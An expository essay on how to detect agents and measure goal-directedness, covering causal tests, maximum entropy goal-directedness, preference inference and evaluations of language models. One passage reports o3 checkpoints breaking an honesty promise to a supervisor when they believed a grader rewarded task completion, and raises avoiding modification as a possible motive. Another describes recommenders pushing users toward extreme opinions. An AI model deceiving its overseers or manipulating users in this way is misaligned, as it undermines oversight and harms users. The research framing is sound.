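The repeated-trials picture also assumes that a decision rule stays fixed within a trial. Leventov objected that an agent that can reflect may switch its rule after a single event, and that other agents may plan around that. An experimenter testing a language model therefore has to specify which part of the conversation establishes the rule and which part measures it.

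Two experiments from late 2026 test how systems adapt to consequences they have to discover for themselves. In *EvoBelief* (2026), an agent built on a language model has to open a locked door, and the key that works changes without notice after 20 of 40 episodes. An agent with a frozen world model solved 1.3% of the episodes, while one that ran experiments and revised its rules solved 69.6%. The advantage remained when the experimenters shuffled the names of all the colours and rooms, so the agent wasn't relying on familiar words. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tests models that predict what actions will do from a few recorded examples. Examples from a world with the right rules helped even when the layout differed, while examples with the right layout but the wrong rules made performance worse than having no examples. Mixing up which outcome belonged to which action also reduced the benefit,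 although the images and actions were the same, so the useful information was about consequences. Neither experiment tests what the system values, because the experimenters set the task.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, changed the stated consequences of the models' work instead. They had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries, and ranked the outcomes by how much each model seemed to prefer them. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Each model was told that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

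The models could do better work, since judges preferred their writing 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to try hard. The sponsor also affected quality, as work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. By the causal test, the outcomes these models say they prefer are not utilities for the decision of how well to write. But this negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one would have been, because a model might not believe that the sponsor exists.

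Højmark and colleagues tried to solve that problem by changing what a model believes. A model that reads about a new reward in its prompt may doubt the claim, or recognise a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. They therefore further trained two copies of the same model on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. The documents for one copy described the opposite grader preferences to those for the other. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

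They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%. This is close to the causal test, since the experimenters changed what the model believed an action would lead to, and its behaviour changed accordingly. But they did not perform the goal cut, which would require convincing the model that the grader's approval had no further effects. Højmark and colleagues say their measure cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification.

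Even a clear response doesn't show whose goal the experiment has found. If a prompt supplies an objective and the model pursues it, the prompt and the model together may pass the test. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that a model can behave this way without having any objective of its own, and reports that no known experiment has established such an objective from deceptive behaviour. The thermostat poses a similar problem, with its designer in the role of the prompt.

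### One agent or two in an actor-critic system

In some reinforcement learning systems, one component, the actor, chooses an action, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as trying to pick the action with the highest estimate, and the critic as trying to make its estimate match the reward that follows.

Suppose action 1 earns a reward of 10 and action 2 earns 4. The critic outputs these numbers and the actor chooses action 1. The experimenter then swaps the effects of the two actions. If the experimenter holds the critic's rule fixed, the critic still outputs 10 and 4, and the actor still chooses action 1. If the critic can relearn, it outputs 4 and 10, and the actor switches to action 2. The critic therefore adapts directly to how actions affect the world, while the actor adapts only through the critic. The terminal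 edges form two separate groups, so the algorithm finds two agents with different utilities.

The computer scientist Paul Christiano had suggested a seemingly reasonable alternative in which only the critic is an agent and the actor is an ordinary chance variable. The causal test shows that this graph is wrong, because the actor's rule adapts. Under a standard analysis, the graph wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence the world or the reward, because neither lies on the path from the critic's estimate to its accuracy. In fact, the whole system works to obtain reward.

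A modeller can also leave out the critic's estimate and both components' separate goals, keeping only the action, the resulting state and the reward. The indirect route through the critic then becomes a direct arrow, and the test finds one agent that acts to obtain reward. Kenton and colleagues consider this less detailed graph accurate too. Leventov, working from a textbook version of the algorithm, preferred a single agent and treated the critic's estimates as part of the mechanism behind the actor's choice.

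### An influence that the ordinary graph hides

A system that recommends videos may push people towards extreme opinions if extreme viewers are easier to predict and click more. As a remedy, Everitt and others had proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. In the ordinary graph of this design, a recommendation affects the user's later opinions, but those opinions don't affect the predicted clicks. The system therefore seems to have no incentive to change the user's opinions.

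The conclusion depends on where the predictions come from. Suppose that, in past data, angry videos made moderate users angrier, so they clicked 8 links afterwards, while moderate users who watched calm videos clicked 5. A predictor fitted to these data predicts 8 clicks from a moderate user who sees an angry video, so the system recommends angry videos. If the videos had not affected opinions, users who watched the angry ones might have clicked only 3 links. A predictor fitted to those data would predict 3 clicks, and the system would recommend calm videos.

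The recommender's decision rule depends on how people's opinions respond to its recommendations, even though none of its predictions are about changes of opinion. In the mechanised graph, an arrow runs from the mechanism for later opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks, and another from the mechanism for predicted clicks to the decision rule. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on the user. The adaptation happens when developers collect new data and retrain the recommender, so here too the agent includes its training process.

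If the developers calculate predicted clicks with a fixed formula, the first arrow disappears and the original safety argument may hold. The ordinary graph is the same in both cases, so Kenton and colleagues advise trusting incentive analysis of ordinary graphs only when no mechanism apart from the decision rules depends on another mechanism. Leventov argued instead that the original graph wrongly draws the model of the user as an ordinary variable, when it is a mechanism learned from observing the user.

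### Two agents merged and one missed

Kenton and colleagues report two kinds of system that violate Assumption 1 and that their algorithms get wrong. The first is a human and a robot that share a utility, where the human knows what they want and the robot has to infer it from the human's actions. Every decision by either of them has a terminal edge from the same utility, so Algorithm 2 assigns all the decisions to a single agent. This matters because designers of AI assistants often aim for this arrangement. Kenton and colleagues believe that the mechanised graph is correct and only the grouping fails. They suggest that a condition on what each agent remembers of its earlier decisions might separate the human and the robot, but leave this to future work.

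The algorithms can also miss an agent whose decision affects its utility only through someone else's policy. For example, a town council decides how often to patrol a car park, and drivers decide whether to pay. Drivers care about the fee and fines, while the council cares only whether drivers pay. A patrol on a given day comes too late to change who has paid, so no path leads from the patrol to the council's utility. But drivers will pay more often if they know the council patrols often.

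The experimenter tests for adaptation by holding the drivers' rule fixed. The patrols then make no difference to payment, so the council has no reason to change them. The algorithm therefore labels both the patrols and the council's utility as chance variables, even though a council that patrols to deter non-payment is acting for a reason. Kenton and colleagues note that their assumptions about best responses rule out such strategies, and they leave open which real agents learn to use them.

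### Labels that depend on the choice of variables

A designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. Kenton and colleagues use this example to show that the labels change with the variables in the model:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness | Thermometer |
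| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness | None |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer | None |

If the model omits a decision, the test may label that decision's direct effects as decisions instead. If it omits a utility, the test may label that utility's direct causes as utilities. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn to keep it green. If his sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, although he can still walk around his garden.

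Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before judging any of these:

- A person with a stick might include the stick or not, and a learning program might include its random number generator or not. Properties such as which policy is best can change with the boundary.
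- Whether a system originates its actions depends on the causal variables, for which Abel and colleagues cite the causal test itself.
- Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of outputting 20 degrees, so an observer needs a principle for excluding trivial goals.
- A fixed rule that responds to its inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, and not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

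The last of these is the disagreement over whether a frozen language model adapts. Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame made up of such choices, which they call arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof to future work.

An answer can depend on the frame and still be right or wrong within it. A train passenger's speed depends on whether it is measured relative to the carriage or the ground, but either measurement can be wrong. Kenton and colleagues defend the thermometer labels along these lines. With the blueprint in the model, the thermometer's mechanism is the way the factory turns blueprints into thermometers. Without the blueprint, the mechanism is the whole process that determines which thermometers exist, including the designer's choice. The two models don't contradict each other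 because they describe different things. Christiano's actor-critic graph, by contrast, is wrong within its own frame, because an experiment on the variables it contains would show the actor adapting.

This reply answers the objection that the test gives no definite results, but it doesn't settle which frame to use. Kenton and colleagues offer some guidance, such as using only variables that someone knows how to measure and set. Abel and colleagues suggest that the choice might be guided by predictive power, in the spirit of Dennett. If so, the choice is less arbitrary than they claim, though two people who ask whether a deployed model is an agent could still use different variables and both be right. In a later summary, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, Kenton adds the qualification that the algorithm discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

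### The cost of running the test

If every variable in the mouse example has only two values, there are 30 pairs of variables with 16 combinations each, which makes 480 comparisons. The algorithm can stop checking a pair once it finds a difference, but the correct graph has only seven arrows, so the other 23 pairs need all 16 comparisons, or 368 in total. Many comparisons share a set-up, so the experimenter needs 192 different set-ups for the full 480.

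Two values are too few for some of the mechanisms. The floor needs four settings: carry the mouse where it chose to go, carry it the opposite way, always put it on the left, or always put it on the right. The cheese also needs four, which raises the number of set-ups to 640 before the experimenter makes either cut. But an experimenter who already knows that interventions on single trials come too late to affect the mouse's rule can learn how the rule responds from just the 16 combinations of floor and cheese settings.

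The test quickly becomes impractical for larger systems. Ten ordinary variables and their ten mechanisms would require almost 100 million comparisons, even with only two values each. When a forum commenter asked how much computation the test needs, Kenton suggested merging variables. He expected this would usually preserve whether a system contains any agent, though not how many agents it contains or which variables are decisions. Kenton had no results to support this, and it can't hold for every simplification, because a model that left out both the mouse's position and the cheese would contain nothing for the mouse to adapt to.

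Noise makes the problem worse. The algorithm draws an arrow if any comparison shows a difference, and it assumes that the experimenter knows the exact probabilities. With a limited number of trials, a conventional statistical test finds a difference 5% of the time when there is none. Over 16 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive is 56%, so the algorithm could draw more than half of the arrows that should be absent. A stricter test would prevent most of these errors, but it would require many more trials.

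Software developers can restart a program or copy it, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, but nobody can return a government or a firm to its original state and let it learn under different conditions. Real systems also fall short of the best responses that the proof assumes. A system that learns slowly may seem not to adapt at all, and a program that settles on a different, equally good policy each time it is retrained may seem to adapt even when its choices don't affect how well it does.

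In the forum discussion of Kenton and colleagues' post, Everitt called practical algorithms almost irrelevant. A commenter pointed out that *Discovering Agents* repeatedly refers to empirical data and real systems. Everitt replied that the experiment only has to be possible in principle, but conceded having put the earlier claim too strongly and agreed that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment.

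Even a hypothetical experiment needs a rule for which actions count as the intended intervention. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show that a causal model can't be refuted if an action counts as the intended intervention only when its results match the model's predictions. Whenever an experiment contradicts the model, its defender can say that the experimenter didn't perform the right intervention. Under that rule, every model that fits the original observations passes.

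The causal test requires mechanism interventions that the agent can learn about, so someone who believes the mouse is an agent can always explain away a failure. If the mouse still goes right after the cheese has moved, they can say it hasn't noticed. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that experimenters have to decide which actions count as which interventions without relying on the model under test. For example, experimenters might decide in advance that 500 practice trials are enough for the mouse to learn where the cheese is. If it still goes right after that, it has failed the test.

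## Measuring goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts behaviour

A mouse that goes towards the cheese on 80% of trials falls between a perfect cheese-seeker and a mouse that moves at random. The causal test, which looks for adaptation to changed consequences, can only classify the mouse's choice as a decision or not. MacDermott and colleagues argue that a graded measure fits Dennett's view better, because a goal can be more or less useful for predicting what a system does. An observer who knows how the environment works can also estimate this measure from recorded behaviour, without changing the ice and waiting for the mouse to learn.

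### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two descriptions of the same behaviour. A device description gives the system's output for each input, while an agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system usually picks the best action for reaching it. For a falling stone, the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain the curve of its path, while Newton's laws predict it directly. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. For the neural network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo, a device description is a huge list of numbers, while an agent description needs only the goal of winning at Go.

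To turn this into a calculation, the observer gives each description a probability of one half before watching the system. Each description makes the observed actions more or less probable, and Bayes' rule converts those figures into a probability that the system is an agent:

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]

The observer doesn't know which goal or which device it might be, so each figure is a weighted average over many candidates.

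Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When described as a device, the triangle chooses each move based on its last move and what is in the cell in front of it. When described as an agent, it takes the shortest route to one of the balloons but makes mistakes at an unknown rate. The table gives the negative log probability of the moves under each description, so a lower number means that the description predicts the moves better.

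| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

When the triangle goes straight to a balloon, the gap is 6.85, which means the moves are about 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. The slow route also counts as agent-like, because the balloon is hard to reach and few simple devices would reach it at all.

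The result depends on which agents the observer considers. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to a different one. When the observer considered only agents that never change goals, the agent description scored 92.1, worse than the device description's 64.5. When Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes of goal, the agent description's score fell to 30.3, making it clearly the better description.

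Another limit is that the calculation compares only two descriptions, so it can favour one even when both predict poorly. It gives a 92% probability that the randomly moving triangle is a device, but assigning a probability of one in four to every move would have scored 138.6, better than either description.

Kenton and colleagues object that if a system has very few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between left and right, "it goes right" is already too short for any goal to compress. More trials would rule out chance, but they might not show whether a goal describes the behaviour better, since "go where the smell is" is about as short as "get the cheese". Kenton and colleagues also object that the comparison may count accidentally optimal systems, such as the rock in the pipe, as agents because it considers only what a system actually does.

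### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the device description with a uniform guess, which gives every available action the same probability. In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it moves either towards the cheese or away from it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much the hypothesis that the mouse is after the cheese improves on the uniform guess in predicting its moves.

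The hypothesis has to cover mice that want the cheese but make mistakes. So for each average level of success a mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches that level. They call these maximum entropy policies, because entropy measures randomness. Using them adds no assumptions about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success. For a single choice, the policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At β = 0 it picks both actions with equal probability, and as β grows it almost always picks the better one.

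The score is that of whichever maximum entropy policy predicts the behaviour best:

MEG = max E[ Σ ( ln P(action taken) − ln(1/number of actions) ) ]

P is the probability that the maximum entropy policy gives to the action, the sum runs over all of the system's decisions, and the average is over what the system actually does. For the mouse, the calculation gives:

- **Always towards the cheese.** The best-fitting policy gives each move a probability of 1, so the score is ln 1 − ln ½ = ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).
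- **Towards the cheese 80% of the time.** The best-fitting policy also goes towards it 80% of the time. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, so the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.
- **Towards the cheese half the time.** The best-fitting policy is the uniform guess itself, and the score is 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. Because β can be negative, the maximum entropy policies include some that get the cheese as rarely as possible, and one of these predicts the fleeing mouse perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that never getting the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as always getting it. They note that anyone who disagrees can make the score negative for a system that does worse than chance, but they use the unsigned version.

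Choosing the best β also stops the score from depending on the arbitrary scale of the utilities. Doubling every utility leaves the preferences unchanged, but with β fixed at 1 it would raise the average log probability for a mouse that always finds the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018. Refitting β offsets the doubling, so the score stays the same.

The highest possible score for a decision is the logarithm of the number of options, so a decision with more options can provide more evidence of a goal. A single optimal choice between two options is only twice as probable if the system is pursuing the goal as it is if the system is choosing at random. This partly answers Kenton and colleagues' objection about small action spaces, because such a choice still provides weak evidence.

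Their objection about accidental success still applies. A clockwork mouse that only turns right scores 0 when the cheese is equally often on either side, because it finds the cheese half the time. If the cheese is always on the right, the clockwork mouse scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that follows the smell of the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour under interventions might distinguish true goals from goals that merely fit one environment, but they leave this to future work.

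### When the goal is unknown

An observer who suspects that a system has a goal but doesn't know which one can calculate the score for each utility function in a class and take the highest. For a mouse that either gets the cheese or doesn't, the observer only has to consider three utility functions: the mouse likes the cheese, dislikes it or doesn't care.

The class has to exclude trivial goals. For example, measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it outputs would be pointless. MacDermott and colleagues therefore specify which variables the goal may concern, such as positions in a grid, and leave out the system's own actions.

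The measure can't separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect an outcome only through some intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for that variable as for the outcome. If the mouse's choice affects whether it eats only by changing its position, the mouse will seem at least as directed towards the position as towards the cheese. The causal test uses the goal cut to tell these apart. The theorem is still useful in practice, because evidence of a distant goal should also appear in how the system affects nearer variables.

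The experiments used a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row. The system started in the top left corner and had to reach the top right, while wind blew it one square towards the cliff with probability 0.3. It received +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues scored each policy against this reward and against the best utility function that a small neural network could find.

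Policies that moved at random more often scored lower for both the true reward and the learned utility. With 10% random moves, the scores were 2.4 and 26.1 respectively. With 50%, they fell to 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90%, both were below 0.1. The gap at 10% is probably large partly because maximum entropy policies make mistakes less often when those mistakes lose more reward, whereas these policies moved at random just as often beside the cliff as elsewhere.

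MacDermott and colleagues then made the task easier by enlarging the goal, and scored an optimal policy each time:

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the learned utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The scores for the true reward mostly fall as more policies would do well, because success is then weaker evidence that a system is pursuing the goal. The learned scores stay high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a goal covering only those squares predicts its route better than the true reward does. The network may not find the best utility function, so its scores are only lower bounds. This is probably why it scores lower than the true reward in the first row.

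### The same behaviour fits opposite goals

Suppose one mouse hates cheese and flees from it. Another wants cheese but confuses the directions of smells, so it always goes the wrong way. The two mice behave identically, so both score 0.69. Moving the cheese to the other side would not distinguish them either, because both would then go the other way.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general this problem is. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes the person's biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the policy. Any reward function fits any policy, because some planner would always produce that policy from it.

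Their result assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. Whatever an assistant did on the person's behalf, its regret would be at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest program that describes them. They then construct three absurd pairs that fit any policy:

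- The person values nothing, and the planner produces this policy whatever the reward.
- The person values doing exactly what they do at each moment, and the planner always takes the most rewarding action.
- The person dislikes doing exactly what they do, and the planner always takes the least rewarding action.

Any pair of planner and reward that fits the policy must contain enough information to generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The absurd pairs are close to this minimum because they add only a few lines to a description of the policy. We also can't use simplicity to tell a sensible pair from its opposite, because reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few more symbols. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair had the shortest description.

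Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about which choices are irrational, so the policy alone probably doesn't determine which ones are.

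An observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions to infer a goal. These are assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about one another's mistakes. Maximum entropy goal-directedness avoids the problem by assuming that a planner makes mistakes at random, with worse mistakes being less likely. A person with a systematic bias may violate that assumption and get a low score despite trying hard to achieve a goal.

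### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Several of their arguments use variations of the mouse and cheese example, so we can check what MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives in each case.

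If there is no cheese in the grid, every policy is equally good at finding it, so every policy scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that random wandering then looks the same as the pursuit of cheese. They acknowledge that the score is 0, but note that this is also the highest score any mouse could get there, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right about this, but it is a limit on the evidence available in an empty grid. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that there isn't one, and an observer can get more evidence by putting the cheese back.

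In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. If every route has the same utility, every policy has the same expected utility, and the most random policy that achieves it is the uniform guess, so the score is 0 whether or not the model includes the routes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the score may depend on whether the modeller counts the different routes as affecting the mouse's utility. However, a modeller could get a higher score only by supposing that the mouse cares which route it takes, which is a different hypothesis about its goal.

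Their argument about the detail of goals is more damaging. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar might want that piece, any cheese, anything yellow, or an end to its hunger. If all of these goals lead to the same moves, they get the same score. An experimenter could test whether the mouse wants anything yellow by offering it a yellow sponge, but each such test leaves finer distinctions untested. The cliff experiment has the same difficulty, since the narrower goal fitted the optimal policy better than the reward the policy was optimising. A score is evidence for a goal only against the alternatives the observer has considered, in the situations the observer has tried.

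Rajcic and Søgaard also introduce a second mouse. If each mouse's best move depends on the other's, a full analysis requires game theory, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a serious obstacle to measuring real systems that interact with people and each other, but goal-directedness can have a definite value even when it is hard to calculate. If neither mouse reacts to the other's current move, an observer could treat one mouse's habits as part of the environment and score the other's goal-directedness.

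Looking inside a system might avoid these problems. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to recognise goal-directed models from their internal activations. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. Because the experiment used only raw weights and artificial tasks, it provides little evidence about what activations contain, and Rajcic and Søgaard allow that a different classifier might have succeeded.

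They are less opposed to measurement than their title suggests. They accept that these scores can be useful if researchers state the assumptions behind them, and they recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations. Orseau and colleagues had already called their result a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge. The mouse's score is a matter of fact once the observer's frame, including the candidate goals and the environment, is fixed.

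### Measurements on language models

A language model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't make the effort. Maximum entropy goal-directedness gives a low score in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved by using all of its abilities:

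goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its capabilities, even if it did the task badly. A score of 0 means it did no better than choosing at random.

The tasks involved three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In the simplest task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. To estimate the model's ability, Everitt and colleagues first asked it to work out the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts in which a builder made errors of that size and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

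Two blocks picked at random make a tower 15 cm tall on average. If a model can measure blocks well enough to build a 16.8 cm tower but builds a 16.2 cm one, it gains 1.2 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.8 cm, so its score is two thirds.

In a second task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while the environment sometimes replaced its actions with random ones or interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with measuring the heights.

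Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them.

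The scores differed from task performance. No model did the third task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on it because they built as well as their separate building tests predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when building was the whole task but did no better than the others on the larger task, so their scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect something about the models and not just about one prompt.

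Longer conversations can make models perform worse, which might have explained the results. To test this, Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so conversation length did not fully explain the results. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but its performance stayed far below what its abilities allowed.

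The method works only for tasks that divide neatly into parts, and it assumes that models try harder on the parts than on the whole. A model that didn't try hard on the measuring test would seem less able than it is, and its score would be too high. A low score also applies only to the goal in the prompt. If developers trained the model to keep its answers short, it might be pursuing that goal when it stops measuring.

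The tested models are now well behind the leading ones, but later work has extended the approach. In the grid experiment from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, GPT-OSS-20B was given the whole grid as text. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a bias towards one direction.

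Useless objects did distract the model. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the experimenters removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The experimenters suspect the model had learned from games that keys mean progress. A measure based only on the goal in the prompt would count these moves as errors, although they follow a pattern.

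The experimenters compared the model's moves with the map that their probes decoded from its activations. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map, which suggests that many of its failures came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. However, the decoded map predicted the model's moves less well overall than the true grid did, with 82.5% of moves optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% on the true grid. The decoded maps scored higher when the experimenters accepted any of several likely positions for the model and the goal, but this looser standard is also easier to meet by chance.

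In a preliminary test of whether the model uses the map, the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different position. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before its answer. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect, so the experiment does not establish that the model's choices depend on the map the probes recovered.

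## How consistent preferences yield beliefs and causal models

With Savage's theorem, an observer can use a complete ranking of a person's options to derive a probability for every event the person is uncertain about and a utility for every outcome. The observer doesn't need to understand the person's environment or guess their goal, both of which are necessary for measuring how goal-directed a system is.

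Suppose Ann prefers a bet that wins her a prize if it rains tomorrow to a lottery for the same prize in which she holds 3 of the 10 tickets. If she held 4 tickets, she would prefer the lottery. Ann therefore assigns rain a probability between 0.3 and 0.4. We can infer this from her preferences without asking her about probabilities, and whether or not it rains.

### Savage's acts and axioms

*Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) uses "the world" to mean whatever a person is uncertain about. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. If the world is a dozen eggs and any of them may be rotten, there are 4,096 states. An event is a set of states; for example, the event that exactly one egg is rotten contains 12 states.

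An act assigns an outcome to every state. Ann's bet on rain assigns the prize to every state with rain and no prize to the others. The ranking has to cover every possible act, including ones that nobody could offer. Even four states and three outcomes give 81 acts.

Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, set out six axioms that are enough for acts with a finite number of different outcomes:

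| | Axiom | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Ordering | Ann can compare any two acts. If she likes f at least as much as g, and g at least as much as h, she likes f at least as much as h. |
| P2 | Sure-thing principle | If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states don't affect which act she prefers. |
| P3 | Monotonicity | If she prefers one outcome to another, she prefers to get it in any event she considers possible. |
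| P4 | Beliefs independent of tastes | Which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize. |
| P5 | Nontriviality | She prefers some outcome to another. |
| P6 | Event continuity | If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into events so unlikely that changing the outcome in any one of them wouldn't reverse the preference. |

Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, traces P2 to Savage's story about a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Republican would lose, so he should buy without waiting for the result.

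People often violate this principle. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets just adds a prize for yellow to both bets in the first pair, so by P2 the preference should not change. No probabilities fit both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second the opposite. Given such findings, Sunehag and Hutter consider Savage's theory better as a design principle for artificial intelligence than as a description of people in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011).

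### From bets to numbers

As in the earlier coin example, an observer can tell which of two events Ann considers more likely from which one she would rather bet on. P4 ensures that she would bet on the same event whether the prize is a mug or a car.

To turn this ranking of events into numbers, the observer needs equally likely events to compare them with. Suppose Ann doesn't care which ticket she holds in a lottery with ten tickets. She then treats the tickets as equally likely to win. The axioms imply that combining equally likely events gives equally likely results, so each ticket must have a probability of 0.1 and any three together 0.3. By comparing rain with sets of tickets from a 100-ticket lottery, the observer might find that Ann's probability of rain lies between 0.34 and 0.35. Event continuity guarantees events fine enough for any degree of precision, which is why Savage needs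 infinitely many states. Abdellaoui and Wakker prove a version with weaker conditions that also covers some finite cases, such as a fair die.

Once the observer knows the probabilities, they can use them to measure utilities. Suppose the observer assigns a utility of 1 to a car and 0 to getting nothing. If Ann is indifferent between a holiday for certain and a 60% chance of the car, the holiday has a utility of 0.6.

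Savage's theorem guarantees that these numbers reproduce the entire ranking. If an act has outcome x₁ in event E₁, x₂ in event E₂ and so on, then its expected utility is:

EU = P(E₁)u(x₁) + P(E₂)u(x₂) + … + P(Eₙ)u(xₙ)

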